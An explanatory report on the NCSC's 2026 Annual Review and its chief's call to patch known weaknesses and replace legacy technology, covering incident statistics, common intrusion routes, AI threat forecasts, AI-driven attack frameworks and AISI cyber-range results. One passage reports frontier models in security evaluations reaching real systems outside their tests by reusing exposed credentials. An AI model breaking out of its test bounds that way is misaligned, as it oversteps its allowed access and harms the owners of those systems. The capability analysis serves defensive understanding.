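# The NCSC's November 2026 call for UK organisations to fix basic security and replace outdated technology

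## What the NCSC said in November 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government body that advises organisations and the public on cyber security and helps victims of serious attacks. On 3 November 2026 it published its Annual Review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, which its chief executive, Richard Horne, launched with a speech. Horne argued that artificial intelligence (AI) now lets attackers find and use weaknesses that British organisations have put up with for years. He wanted them to start at once on putting basic protections in place and replacing technology that has grown too old to keep secure.

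### An agency that can only advise

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's cyber and signals intelligence agency. In *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, Horne (2024) gave its mission as making the UK "the safest place to live and work online". Its staff write guidance, respond to incidents and run services such as Early Warning, which alerts organisations to signs that someone may have broken into their systems.

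Because the NCSC is part of an intelligence agency, it learns of attacks that victims never make public. For the same reason, outsiders have to take some of its statements on trust. According to The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026), Horne said in a lecture in June that the NCSC was regularly finding and stopping breaches, but he gave no details of them.

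The NCSC cannot make companies follow its advice, so Horne's calls on 3 November, though sharply worded, were requests. When the previous year's Review came out, Joseph Jarnecki, a research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, wrote that the NCSC has a "limited mandate" under which it can issue technical guidance, promote good practice and pay for research into what works. He added that the Review is not, and should not be, a place to announce government policy. Parliament and the regulators are responsible for compelling companies to act. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give regulators tougher powers, as O'Sullivan (2026) explained in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. Under the Bill, the NCSC would receive reports of incidents.

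The NCSC reports on its work and the threats it sees in its Annual Review. The 2026 review covers the NCSC's tenth year, from 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026 (NCSC, 2026). It also includes an assessment of how AI is changing attacks and a chapter on "building strong foundations", which contains most of the advice to organisations.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and technical debt

Horne's case uses a handful of technical terms, and one burglary is enough to explain them.

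A *vulnerability* is any flaw in software, in hardware or in the way someone has set them up that an attacker can use. A *patch* is a software update in which the supplier removes the flaw. If somebody discovers that a bent hairpin opens the lock on a water company's pumping station, and every other lock of that model, for example, the lock has a vulnerability. The equivalent of a patch would be a free replacement part that the lockmaker posts to every customer.

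Fitting the part would mean closing the station for an afternoon, so the manager puts it in a drawer, and does the same with the next two. The postponed work and the risk that comes with it are called *technical debt*, and they grow over time. After ten years the lockmaker no longer makes parts for that door, and the only remedy is a new door. Engineers call technology "legacy" or "end-of-life" when people still use it but either the supplier has stopped supporting it or nobody can update or secure it in practice.

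Then a burglar gets in with a hairpin, padlocks the pump controls and demands money to unlock them. Criminals do this to computers with *ransomware*, malicious software that locks or steals an organisation's data. Because thousands of homes depend on the pumps, the station is part of the country's *critical national infrastructure* (CNI), the systems behind essential services such as power, water, health and transport.

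Something similar happened to Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council of Scotland's Western Isles, which ransomware crippled on 7 November 2023. O'Sullivan reported that the Accounts Commission, the watchdog for Scottish councils, later found that many of the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited had been on record since 2021–22 and that nobody had fixed them. Nothing in his account of the attack involves AI. The case fits the first half of Horne's argument, that the weaknesses were already there, but doesn't support the second half, about what AI adds.

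### The launch speech

*Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) began with a woman running for a train on the London Underground. In one version of her future she slips through the closing doors, gets home early, finds her partner having an affair and changes the course of her life. In the other she misses the train. Horne used this plot, from the 1998 film *Sliding Doors*, to say that Britain stands at a similar fork. The comparison is loose, because the woman catches or misses her train by luck, while Horne's complaint was about choices.

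Horne then forecast "an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" in the coming months. Woollacott (2026), in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, quoted his explanation. Horne said that attackers could now find and exploit vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" on a previously unimagined scale, but that AI had not created new ways to attack.

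Horne's most widely repeated line was: "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap." According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, he meant that organisations keep end-of-life systems running and put off upgrades in the name of "cost efficiency". The NCSC used the same phrase in the summary at the top of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), and followed it with a call for urgent investment in resilience.

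Horne also imagined a day when food is missing from the shelves, the lights are off and businesses have gone under. On that day, he said, "we may have to explain" that we had seen the warning signs and understood the risks, and why "we remained willfully blind". The quotation comes from a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *UK Cyber Chief Warns Firms ‘Willfully Blind’ to Hacking Risk* (2026), whose headline applies the phrase to firms today. Horne was describing an imagined future, and he included himself in "we". Still, the headline isn't wholly unfair, because Martin reports that Horne told executives who fail to act that they will have to look their investors, staff and customers "in the eye and explain".

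The mention of empty shelves was topical because, the day before the speech, fridges and freezers in supermarkets across Europe had suddenly changed temperature. Hackers were the suspected cause, and Horne said the problem had affected a small number of British firms.

O'Sullivan reported that Horne asked leaders to correct their underinvestment in technology, to stop connecting systems to the internet unnecessarily, and to treat Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for five basic technical controls, as "the starting point for cyber security, not the end goal". An internet connection that lets an engineer reach a freezer controller from home may also let a stranger reach it. The advice on Cyber Essentials is aimed at organisations that have already done some work and might think certification is enough.

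A month later Horne made the first request more specific. He told the BBC that any large organisation without a technology renewal programme reporting to its board should have one "by Monday lunch" (Ingham, 2026, *NCSC head warns AI is exposing years of underinvestment in technology*). In that time leaders could put somebody in charge of a plan and have that person report to the people who control the budget, though they could not replace a computer system.

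Much of this had appeared in Horne's speeches earlier in the year. In April, at the NCSC's annual CYBERUK conference in Glasgow, he described AI-driven change and geopolitical tension arriving together, which Infosecurity Magazine reported under the headline *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. He also warned that the most advanced AI was already helping adversaries to find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). On 17 June, at RUSI, he told executives that they would never be done investing in cyber security, and that they should treat it as a "contest" with an opponent rather than a "risk" to manage. The Record treated this as a departure from the agency's usual vocabulary, though Horne had already titled part of his December 2024 speech "The contest". In the June lecture he also forecast that by 2028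 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Reports of both speeches focused mainly on hostile states. In November Horne still named China, Russia and Iran, but he put much more of the blame on neglect at home.

### The argument in four premises

Horne did not number the steps of his case. Put in order, they run like this:

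1. Most attackers get in through known weaknesses.
2. AI lets attackers find and use these weaknesses faster and on a larger scale.
3. Known controls and newer technology would close most of them.
4. Organisations have not acted, because they underinvest.

Therefore organisations should put the basic controls in place and renew their old technology now.

"Weaknesses" in premise 1 covers more than "vulnerabilities". Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the Review's year used familiar methods: known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen login details, and social engineering, which means tricking people into handing something over. Installing patches does not protect against stolen passwords. The NCSC applies the premise to spies as well as criminals. Martin quotes it as saying that even hackers with links to hostile states often used vulnerabilities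 for which the victim had not installed an available patch in time.

In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what attackers are after but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work at greater scale. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. Attackers could use the same simple methods against many more targets.

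Premise 2 is ambiguous, though, about who has to know of a weakness. An attacker might use AI to find organisations that never installed an existing patch, or to find previously unrecorded flaws that have no patch yet. Horne has spoken of both. The June forecast was about known vulnerabilities in old systems, while in December, by Ingham's account, he talked of hackers using AI to uncover previously unknown ones. A firm that has installed every available patch is safe from the first kind of search but still exposed to the second. It can only limit that exposure by keeping few systems within an attacker's reach and installing new patches quickly when they come out.

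Premise 3 goes further than the NCSC's own wording. According to the NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026), the basics remain the best defence against "many of the commodity attacks" now in circulation, meaning common attacks that criminals carry out with widely available tools. That covers much less than most attacks of all kinds. The premise also fits a little awkwardly with Horne's statement in April that hostile states were directly or indirectly behind the majority of the nationally significant incidents his teams handled, because states can afford better tools. The NCSC's remark about state hackers and missing patches partly resolves this tension. The argument for newer technology is different and simpler. Once a supplier stops issuing patches for a system, its flaws will remain however diligent its owner is.

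Premise 4 is about blame. The NCSC wrote in the Review that AI "did not create these cybersecurity weaknesses" and attributed them to "years of technical debt and the failure to implement even basic cyber protections". Saying that a firm *under*invests means that it spends less than it should, but a finance director could answer that the firm weighed the cost of an upgrade against the risk of an attack and made a sensible decision. Horne's description of security as a contest looks like a reply to that argument. If security is a contest, the opponent is the attacker, so a firm learns nothing useful from matching its rivals' spending. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, offered another explanation in 2025, which Martin quotes. Whitehouse wrote that the industry knows how to build secure products, but the commercial incentives to adopt them are too weak. On that view, firms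 are largely responding to market incentives, and a speech to their leaders may not change much.

The conclusion's call to act now depends almost entirely on premise 2. The Record noted in April that officials had warned for years about organisations applying baseline practices such as patching unevenly, so the other three premises would have supported much the same advice long before AI could find flaws. If premise 2 turned out weaker than Horne thinks, the advice would still hold but would no longer be urgent. The argument would suffer more if premise 1 were false, because most attackers would then be getting in by some other route, and these remedies would not stop them however quickly firms applied them.

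## How attackers get into UK organisations

The evidence on how attackers get in is mostly one figure. The NCSC reported in its 2026 Review that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026). Attackers exploited internet-facing applications, sent phishing messages, misused valid accounts, or came in through the remote services that let staff connect from outside.

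None of these methods is new, and their labels are almost word for word those of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK also lists other ways in, such as infected USB sticks and software that someone tampered with before delivery. The remaining 12% presumably includes attacks of that sort, along with cases in which nobody worked out how the attacker got in.

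### The four routes

A *public-facing application* is any program that strangers can reach over the internet, such as a council's website or a server where customers upload documents. The attacker starts with a flaw in a widely used product, scans the internet for machines running that product, and sends each one a request built to trigger the flaw. If the request works, the machine carries out the attacker's instructions. Most intruders then leave themselves a hidden way back in. A patch installed the next day will fix the flaw, but it won't remove an intruder who is already inside and looking for other machines to take over.

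Edinburgh City Council took its website offline in October 2026 after the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, the software behind a large share of the world's websites, according to O'Sullivan. The flaws were not a result of neglect by the council, because no patch had been available a month earlier.

*Phishing* tricks people into giving attackers access. The attacker sends a message that seems to come from a bank, a colleague or a supplier and gives the recipient a reason to hurry. A link leads to a copy of a familiar login page, which sends the attacker any password the victim types in. A good copy then forwards the victim to the real site so nothing seems wrong. In another common version, opening an attached file installs a program that gives the attacker control of the computer.

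An attacker with a *valid account* can log in, and the system treats them as the employee. The username and password might come from an earlier phishing message, a criminal who sells them in bulk, or a leak at an unrelated website where the employee used the same password. Spies also use valid accounts, and they can steal the login details through home routers, which employers cannot patch. The Record reported in April on an NCSC warning that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, was taking over routers in homes and small offices and diverting their traffic through its own servers, where it could pick out login details.

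*External remote services* are the gateways that staff use to reach the internal network from elsewhere. The best known is the virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets a laptop at home work as though it were in the office. Attackers can find these gateways easily because staff must be able to reach them over the internet. They either log in with a stolen password or exploit a flaw in the gateway's software. Either method gets them far into the internal network, because the gateway is designed to give access to it.

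In early October, *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), a weekly newsletter by the NCSC's chief technology officer, reported that attackers were exploiting flaws in Citrix NetScaler Gateway, a remote-access product. Two weeks later, Whitehouse noted "exploitation of VPNs.. again" and linked to reports of an attack on refrigeration units at hundreds of French supermarkets, after which the French authorities issued an alert about the units' remote controllers. On the gateways and VPNs, Whitehouse called on manufacturers to build in better monitoring so that investigators can see what an intruder did. This fits poorly with blaming organisations for neglect, because a customer can install every update promptly and still have a gateway with a flaw that was there when the manufacturer shipped it.

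The four routes also overlap. If a criminal phishes a payroll clerk for a working password and uses it to log in to the company's VPN, that one attack involves three of the routes. The NCSC presumably classifies it by the first step, but another analyst could reasonably choose differently. This choice doesn't affect the 88% total, but it would make a breakdown by route less reliable. Hinton gives no such breakdown, though one would be useful because the remedy depends on the route. Patches fix flaws in applications and gateways, but they don't stop an employee from being tricked into giving away a password.

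### What the 88% can and cannot show

The NCSC can only count the incidents it knows about. Its chapter of lessons from the year, *7 things we learned* (2026), draws on the 337 incidents that its team supported. If the 88% figure is based on the same incidents, it covers at most 337 cases, and fewer once small organisations are excluded. That is a decent sample of serious incidents at large organisations, but a tiny share of all attacks in the country. In the government's 2026 survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, most commonly phishing, according to *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) by ICAEW, the chartered accountants' professional body. That would be hundreds of thousands of firms, most of which had no contact with the NCSC's incident team.

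The sample is probably also biased towards attacks that are easy to notice, because victims call for help when they notice something. An intruder who used a rare and subtle method is less likely to appear in any statistics, so the true share of the four familiar routes may be lower than 88%. The NCSC is part of an intelligence agency and has better sources than most, which should reduce the bias, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

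A bigger problem for premise 1 is that it is about known weaknesses, while the 88% refers to routes. Attackers can use an old route to exploit a flaw that is only hours old. If someone had broken into Edinburgh's website through PHP on the day the flaws were published, the NCSC would have filed the attack under "exploiting public-facing applications" and counted it towards the 88%, just as it would an attack through a flaw that everyone had ignored since 2019.

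The previous year's Review, which covered the twelve months to August 2025, contained some evidence on the age of the flaws. CPO Magazine reported that three vulnerabilities accounted for 29 of the incidents in which the NCSC became involved. They were in Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN product; Fortinet FortiManager, a tool for managing firewalls; and Microsoft SharePoint Server, which organisations use to share documents. Each vulnerability's number in a public register includes a year, which is 2024 for the FortiManager flaw and 2025 for the other two. Those two had therefore been on the register for about eight months at most when attackers used them.

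The magazine describes all three as known vulnerabilities, and the finding supports the NCSC's view that a few well-publicised flaws cause a great deal of damage. But eight months is much shorter than the "decades" in Horne's speech. An organisation has to patch quickly to stay ahead of attackers who use flaws this new, and even one that diligently patches everything at the end of each quarter could have been among the 29.

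### State hackers and known vulnerabilities

Even state-backed attackers, who can afford to find or buy flaws that nobody else knows about, had lately relied mostly on known vulnerabilities, according to Hinton's report on the Review. They had not relied on anything like an "advanced, autonomous end-to-end AI attack". One of the NCSC's seven lessons from the year was that "sophisticated actors don't have to be sophisticated to gain access". Horne had similarly complained in his June lecture that far too many significant incidents were possible "because the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI.

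A vulnerability can be publicly known before its supplier has a patch ready, and until then the victim can do little except disconnect the system. The NCSC, in a line Martin quoted, said state-linked hackers "often" used flaws for which a patch existed but the victim had not installed it in time. Its word "most" referred to known vulnerabilities. The claim that states mostly get in through holes their victims could have patched goes a bit further than either statement, though it may well be true.

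A well-funded attacker also has a sensible reason to use publicly known flaws. A flaw that nobody else has discovered is valuable only while it stays secret, and every use risks revealing it. A spy agency would therefore keep it for targets it can't reach otherwise and use known flaws wherever they still work. If so, the finding is better evidence of how badly defended the victims were than of what would happen if they improved. Some states would give up, but others would use their secret flaws, at least against a power grid or a ministry. Fixing the known flaws would still be worthwhile on this view, because it would force attackers to use scarce secret ones and would probably reduce the number of targets. But it would prevent fewer attacks than the finding seems to suggest.

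Evidence from after the Review also points to known weaknesses. In late November Whitehouse quoted an NCSC blog post about recent incidents in which AI agents had probed organisations' internet-facing services one after another. The NCSC wrote that the agents had exploited no new weaknesses, but that the attacks were faster and more persistent than before.

### The Western Isles

Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, a council, in November 2023. Many of its weaknesses had been on record since 2021–22. Two years after the attack, the council was still dealing with backlogs in its services, according to a report on the audit that O'Sullivan links to.

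If "2021–22" means the financial year, as it normally does in council accounts, it ended in March 2022, and the council had at least nineteen months before the attack to work through a list of its own problems. Microsoft released its patch for the SharePoint flaw in July 2025, after attacks had begun, and the 2025 Review's year ended in August, so a firm that patched too late was a few weeks late at most. Horne's phrase "tolerated for far too long" therefore describes the council very well, but it is a poor description of some of the 29 incidents.

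The council's case shows that leaving known weaknesses unfixed can lead to a disaster, but not how often it does. Auditors write special reports on organisations where things went wrong, and many others must have old lists of unfixed weaknesses without having been attacked. O'Sullivan also says that "many" of the exploited vulnerabilities were on record, so some may not have been. If one of those would have been enough to let the attackers in, fixing the recorded ones would have slowed them down but not kept them out. O'Sullivan does not say which of the four routes they took.

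Another Scottish case in the same article involved an attack through a supplier. In 2025 Glasgow City Council took services offline after malicious activity was detected on servers that a third-party supplier ran for it, and the council warned that the intruders might have taken customers' data. The attackers may well have used one of the four usual routes against the supplier, but because the weakness was in the supplier's systems, patching the council's own computers would not have helped.

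Attacks on Scottish public bodies are fairly common, and most attract less attention than these two. The Scottish Cyber Coordination Centre helped respond to 183 incidents between 2018 and early 2026, by its own count in the *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* (2026). These ranged from low-impact attempts to flood a website with traffic to ransomware and major break-ins. The total depends heavily on what is counted as an incident, as do the NCSC's figures.

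### A fall that nobody has explained

The number of attacks is little evidence of how attackers get in, so premise 1 could be true whether attacks are many or few. But the number does affect how urgent Horne's appeal is. In the week he warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents, the NCSC reported a sharp fall in serious ones.

An incident counts as "nationally significant" if it has a substantial impact on the country's security, economy or critical infrastructure (Security on Screen, *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*). In practice this means the top three categories of the severity scale that the NCSC shares with the police. The 2024–25 figures below come from that article and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents*, and the 2025–26 figures come from Hinton.

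| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents the NCSC supported | 429 | 337 | −21% |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |
| Nationally significant, per week | 3.9 | 1.5 | −61% |
| Nationally significant, as a share of those supported | 48% | 24% | halved |

The table shows that organisations sent in slightly more reports than before, but the NCSC took on about a fifth fewer cases and judged a far smaller proportion of them to be serious. Attacks may have become milder, or the staff who categorise incidents may have become stricter. We can't determine which from the published figures.

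The total may depend heavily on how people sort incidents. In 2024–25 no incident reached category 1, a national emergency, and only 18 reached category 2, "highly significant". The other 186, about nine-tenths of the total, were in category 3, the lowest that counts. A small change in where people draw the line for that category could therefore add or remove many incidents, and "substantial impact" leaves them a good deal of room for judgement.

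The fall is also hard to reconcile with Horne's statement to the CYBERUK conference in April that his teams were handling four nationally significant incidents a week. The Record reported that the rate had held relatively steady since he first disclosed it in October 2025. At that rate, there would have been about 104 incidents in the 26 weeks or so from October to April, but the Review's total for the whole year is 80. Horne may have been repeating the old rate without a fresh count, the NCSC may have downgraded some incidents once it understood them better, or it may have changed how it counts them.

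In June, Horne gave another figure. The Record reported that his teams had dealt with more than 200 incidents involving critical infrastructure or the organisations around it in the year to May, and that the NCSC believed states were behind about three-quarters of them. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* makes clear that this was the year to May 2026, so it overlaps by nine months with the year of the 80. The two figures need not contradict each other. Horne also spoke of finding breaches before the intruders' intent became clear, and an unused foothold in a water company's network may involve critical infrastructure without having had a substantial impact on it. Two hundred a year is also about four a week, so the April and June statements may have drawn on the same tally under different names, but that is only a guess.

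The Review does not explain the fall. It does caution, in a passage Hinton quotes, that incident reporting "does not follow a simple year-on-year trend" and that past peaks have often reflected a small number of very significant incidents. The longer series fits this fairly well. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant incidents in 2023–24, then 204, then 80, so the middle year looks unusual and the latest looks like a return to normal. The three vulnerabilities in the 2025 Review can't account for the gap, although one flaw in a popular product can produce many victims. Even if all 29 incidents linked to them were nationally significant, removing them leaves 175, still more than double the latest figure.

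The NCSC also suggested that its Early Warning service had probably prevented some incidents. This is plausible, because the service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins during the year. But it was already running in the year with 204 incidents, so it would explain a drop of this size only if it had become much more effective since then.

Hinton asked the NCSC what had caused the change and whether it had measured the two years in the same way. The NCSC had not replied when the article came out on 3 November, the day of the launch, and it seems not to have answered publicly in the month since. Until it does, it would be rash to conclude from the 61% fall in the published number that attacks have fallen.

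Reading it as a fall in harm would be even more rash, because an incident count includes each attack once, however much damage it does. The Review's case study is the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which reported about £196 million in direct costs. Hinton notes that the Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost to the whole country at £1.9 billion, with much of the damage spreading to suppliers.

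The published figures don't support Horne's forecast, but it could still be right, because last year's incident count is a poor guide to next year's if attackers have just acquired a much better tool. The case for expecting a rise has to rest on how AI helps attackers.

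## What AI changes for attackers and defenders

The NCSC thinks AI's greatest effect for attackers will be "the acceleration and scaling of existing tactics", as quoted by Hinton. The agency's incident team had seen attackers use AI tools, but none of those uses had made a new class of attack possible.

A new class of attack is one that existing defences weren't designed to stop. Ransomware was once an example, because it let criminals make money from data that only the victim would pay for. Acceleration is a smaller change, in which attackers use the same simple techniques on far more targets in less time. Existing defences are no weaker than before, but a remote pumping station is now at greater risk if its manager was relying on nobody bothering to attack it.

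The NCSC can warn about AI and still prescribe basic security because, if attacks stay the same in kind, the same controls ought to stop them. But some controls work only while attackers are slow. A firm that installs patches every three months is fairly safe if criminals need four months to exploit a newly published flaw, but highly exposed if they need four days, even though the attack is of a familiar kind. A firm can therefore rely on the NCSC's distinction to decide which controls it needs, but not to judge how well it has to run them.

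### Where AI saves an attacker time

According to The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC says in the Review that AI is speeding up reconnaissance, social engineering, vulnerability discovery and exploit development.

*Reconnaissance* means finding out what a target has connected to the internet. Programs have scanned the internet automatically for decades, but a person had to read the results and notice that one machine out of three thousand was, for example, a forgotten test server. A language model can read all three thousand entries without the boredom that makes people miss things.

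The slow part of *social engineering* is research. A message that mentions the right supplier and invoice works better than a generic one, but a person might need an hour to research one finance director. A model can research hundreds of people and write to each of them in good English.

Finding new vulnerabilities used to require rare expertise, because it means reading a program's code for mistakes that its own developers missed. An attacker then needs an *exploit*, a working method of using the mistake to gain access. AI speeds up both steps. According to The IT Nerd, the NCSC worries that this could let attackers use a flaw before organisations have installed the patch. AI models can also write malware.

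AI helps criminals less with the work that follows a break-in. A ransomware gang still has to negotiate with the victim, wait for an answer and launder the money, and breaking in faster doesn't shorten the wait. If breaking in becomes ten times quicker, the number of attacks will probably rise much less than tenfold.

### The forecasts for 2028

The NCSC's forecasts come from its NCSC Assessment team, whose analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers the team's forecasts to 2028.

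In every judgement they make, NCSC analysts express their confidence in words that each stand for a fixed range of probabilities. Otherwise one reader might take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across the British government, created the scale. The table shows its terms beside some of the agency's predictions about AI.

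| Term | Probability | NCSC judgement about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | AI will go on making parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient (2025, looking to 2027) |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | A ransomware attack on British CNI will involve AI malware by 2028 (November 2026) |
| Likely | 55–75% | Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology, at scale and across CNI, by 2028 (June 2026) |
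| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | – |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | AI will fundamentally change what attackers are after (November 2026) |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | – |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | – |

The NCSC's forecasts of "likely" in June and "highly likely" in November are about different events, as EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) points out. In RUSI's summary, the June forecast was of attacks "at scale" across critical infrastructure, which would take many attacks in several sectors, whereas a single attack would fulfil the November forecast. One attack is more probable than many, so the NCSC could have given the higher probability in November without having grown more worried about the threat.

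The June forecast is also the most relevant to Horne's demand for new technology, because it mentions old systems and known flaws. The ransomware forecast, which got most of the attention, doesn't mention either.

According to Hinton, the NCSC called it "highly likely AI malware will be used in a ransomware attack on UK CNI". That forecast would come true whether AI carried out the attack or only helped with it. A criminal might ask a chatbot to write part of the ransomware and then do everything else by hand. The malware might query an AI model while it runs, to decide which files to lock. Or an AI system might carry out the attack itself, choosing the victim, breaking in, spreading through the network and locking the data, with a person involved only at the start.

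Hinton mentions "an AI-built ransomware crew" that still got in with stolen passwords. If a crew like that used stolen passwords to lock a hospital's records next year, the forecast would arguably have come true, and the lesson for the hospital would be to protect its passwords better.

Horne's June figures also suggest that the forecast is safer than it sounds. They imply roughly 50 infrastructure incidents a year that the NCSC did not link to states, and criminals were presumably behind some of them. Somebody will therefore almost certainly attack British infrastructure with ransomware before the end of 2028. The main uncertainty is whether the malware will count as "AI malware", but criminals probably write code with AI, as programmers of all kinds now do.

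The press mostly shortened this to "AI-powered attack", as in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), and the NCSC did the same in the headline of its own press release. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* dropped the word "likely" from the June forecast. "By 2028" is also ambiguous. It gives a period of less than fourteen months if it means before the year begins, and nearly twenty-six if it means before the year ends. The "two years" in the press release suggests the longer period.

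The forecasts about states are less precise. Martin reported at the launch that the NCSC expects China and Russia to be using AI "routinely" in their cyber operations by 2028. "Routinely" describes how often they will use it and is not a term on the probability scale. It is hard to imagine a large intelligence service not using AI routinely by 2028, at least for tasks such as translating stolen material.

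Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned to use AI" against British infrastructure and other strategic targets. "Highly likely" refers to China's intent, while "best positioned" ranks China against other hostile states. Horne gave no probability that an attack would follow. The Straits Times notes that China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied such accusations.

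A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of this kind wrong. If 2028 ends without an AI ransomware attack on a British hospital or power company, the NCSC can fairly say that it allowed a 10 to 20% chance of no attack. Outsiders could judge the forecasters only by collecting many of their "highly likely" predictions and checking whether 80 to 90% came true.

### Attacks since September

Horne's own forecast was for the coming months, so it should be judged on current evidence. When he made it, software makers were finding and fixing flaws at a remarkable rate. Horne said the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But according to Martin, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

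On 22 June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that links Britain with the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, put out a joint warning about AI, which they rarely do. Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarises it. The agencies had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient, and they expected the risk to grow over the following months. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. More than four months later, AI had helped suppliers produce many new patches but had helped attackers much less, which was somewhat at odds with the warning.

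There are innocent explanations. When a supplier's own AI finds a flaw, the supplier can fix it before criminals learn of it, so a rise in discoveries may be partly good news. Attackers may not have needed new flaws while so many old ones still worked, as we would expect from Horne's first premise. The attacks may also have been delayed.

In a blog post on 24 November, three weeks after the launch, the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools and run it in a loop, where it selects a tool and uses the output to choose the next step. Security specialists built them for authorised attacks on their clients' networks, and criminals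 have adopted them.

The most prominent of these tools is Artex, which was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. The NCSC named five others, but focused more on what the tools have in common. They work faster than a human attacker without such tools, search exhaustively, learn from their failures immediately and cost little to run. Attackers pair them with cheap open models, or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers.

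The post supports the Review on new classes of attack, because the agents exploited only old weaknesses, with tools already available to ordinary attackers. A forgotten key, or an unprotected connection through which programs exchange data, might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network from which an agent or a person could carry on. In the latter cases, the line between "AI malware used in an attack" and "AI carries out the attack" is already blurred.

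Agents behave in much the same way when nobody intends a crime. During security evaluations over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in most cases they used basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details.

The November post supports Horne's prediction, because it is the first clear statement from the NCSC that attackers are using AI agents on British organisations in growing numbers. It is consistent with what Martin reported on 3 November, because attacks by AI agents can multiply from a small base without much effect on the total. The Review's incident count stops at the end of August, so it can't include any of the rise.

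But "a marked rise" is vague and could mean an increase from five attacks to thirty. Attackers may also have switched to agents to run the same tools they used to run by hand, which would raise the AI share of attacks without raising the total. And the NCSC can count only the AI it recognises. Victims notice the current frameworks because they set off a lot of alarms, but a phishing email written by a chatbot looks like any other well-written email. AI use in attacks could therefore be much higher than the NCSC sees, and it may become harder to detect, because the agency expects that later frameworks could be stealthier.

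### What the newest models can do in tests

Reports from victims show what attackers chose to do with the models they had. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses *cyber ranges* to test what the best models could do. A cyber range is a simulated company network that a model has to break into from start to finish without help.

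In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that involves a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it soon afterwards, but in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On separate short, expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4.

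AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, designed as the network of a fictional firm with valuable research to protect. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wrote in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim was to see whether models could discover and exploit a path of their own.

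Two of OpenAI's models did so the first time AISI used the range. The figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
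| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

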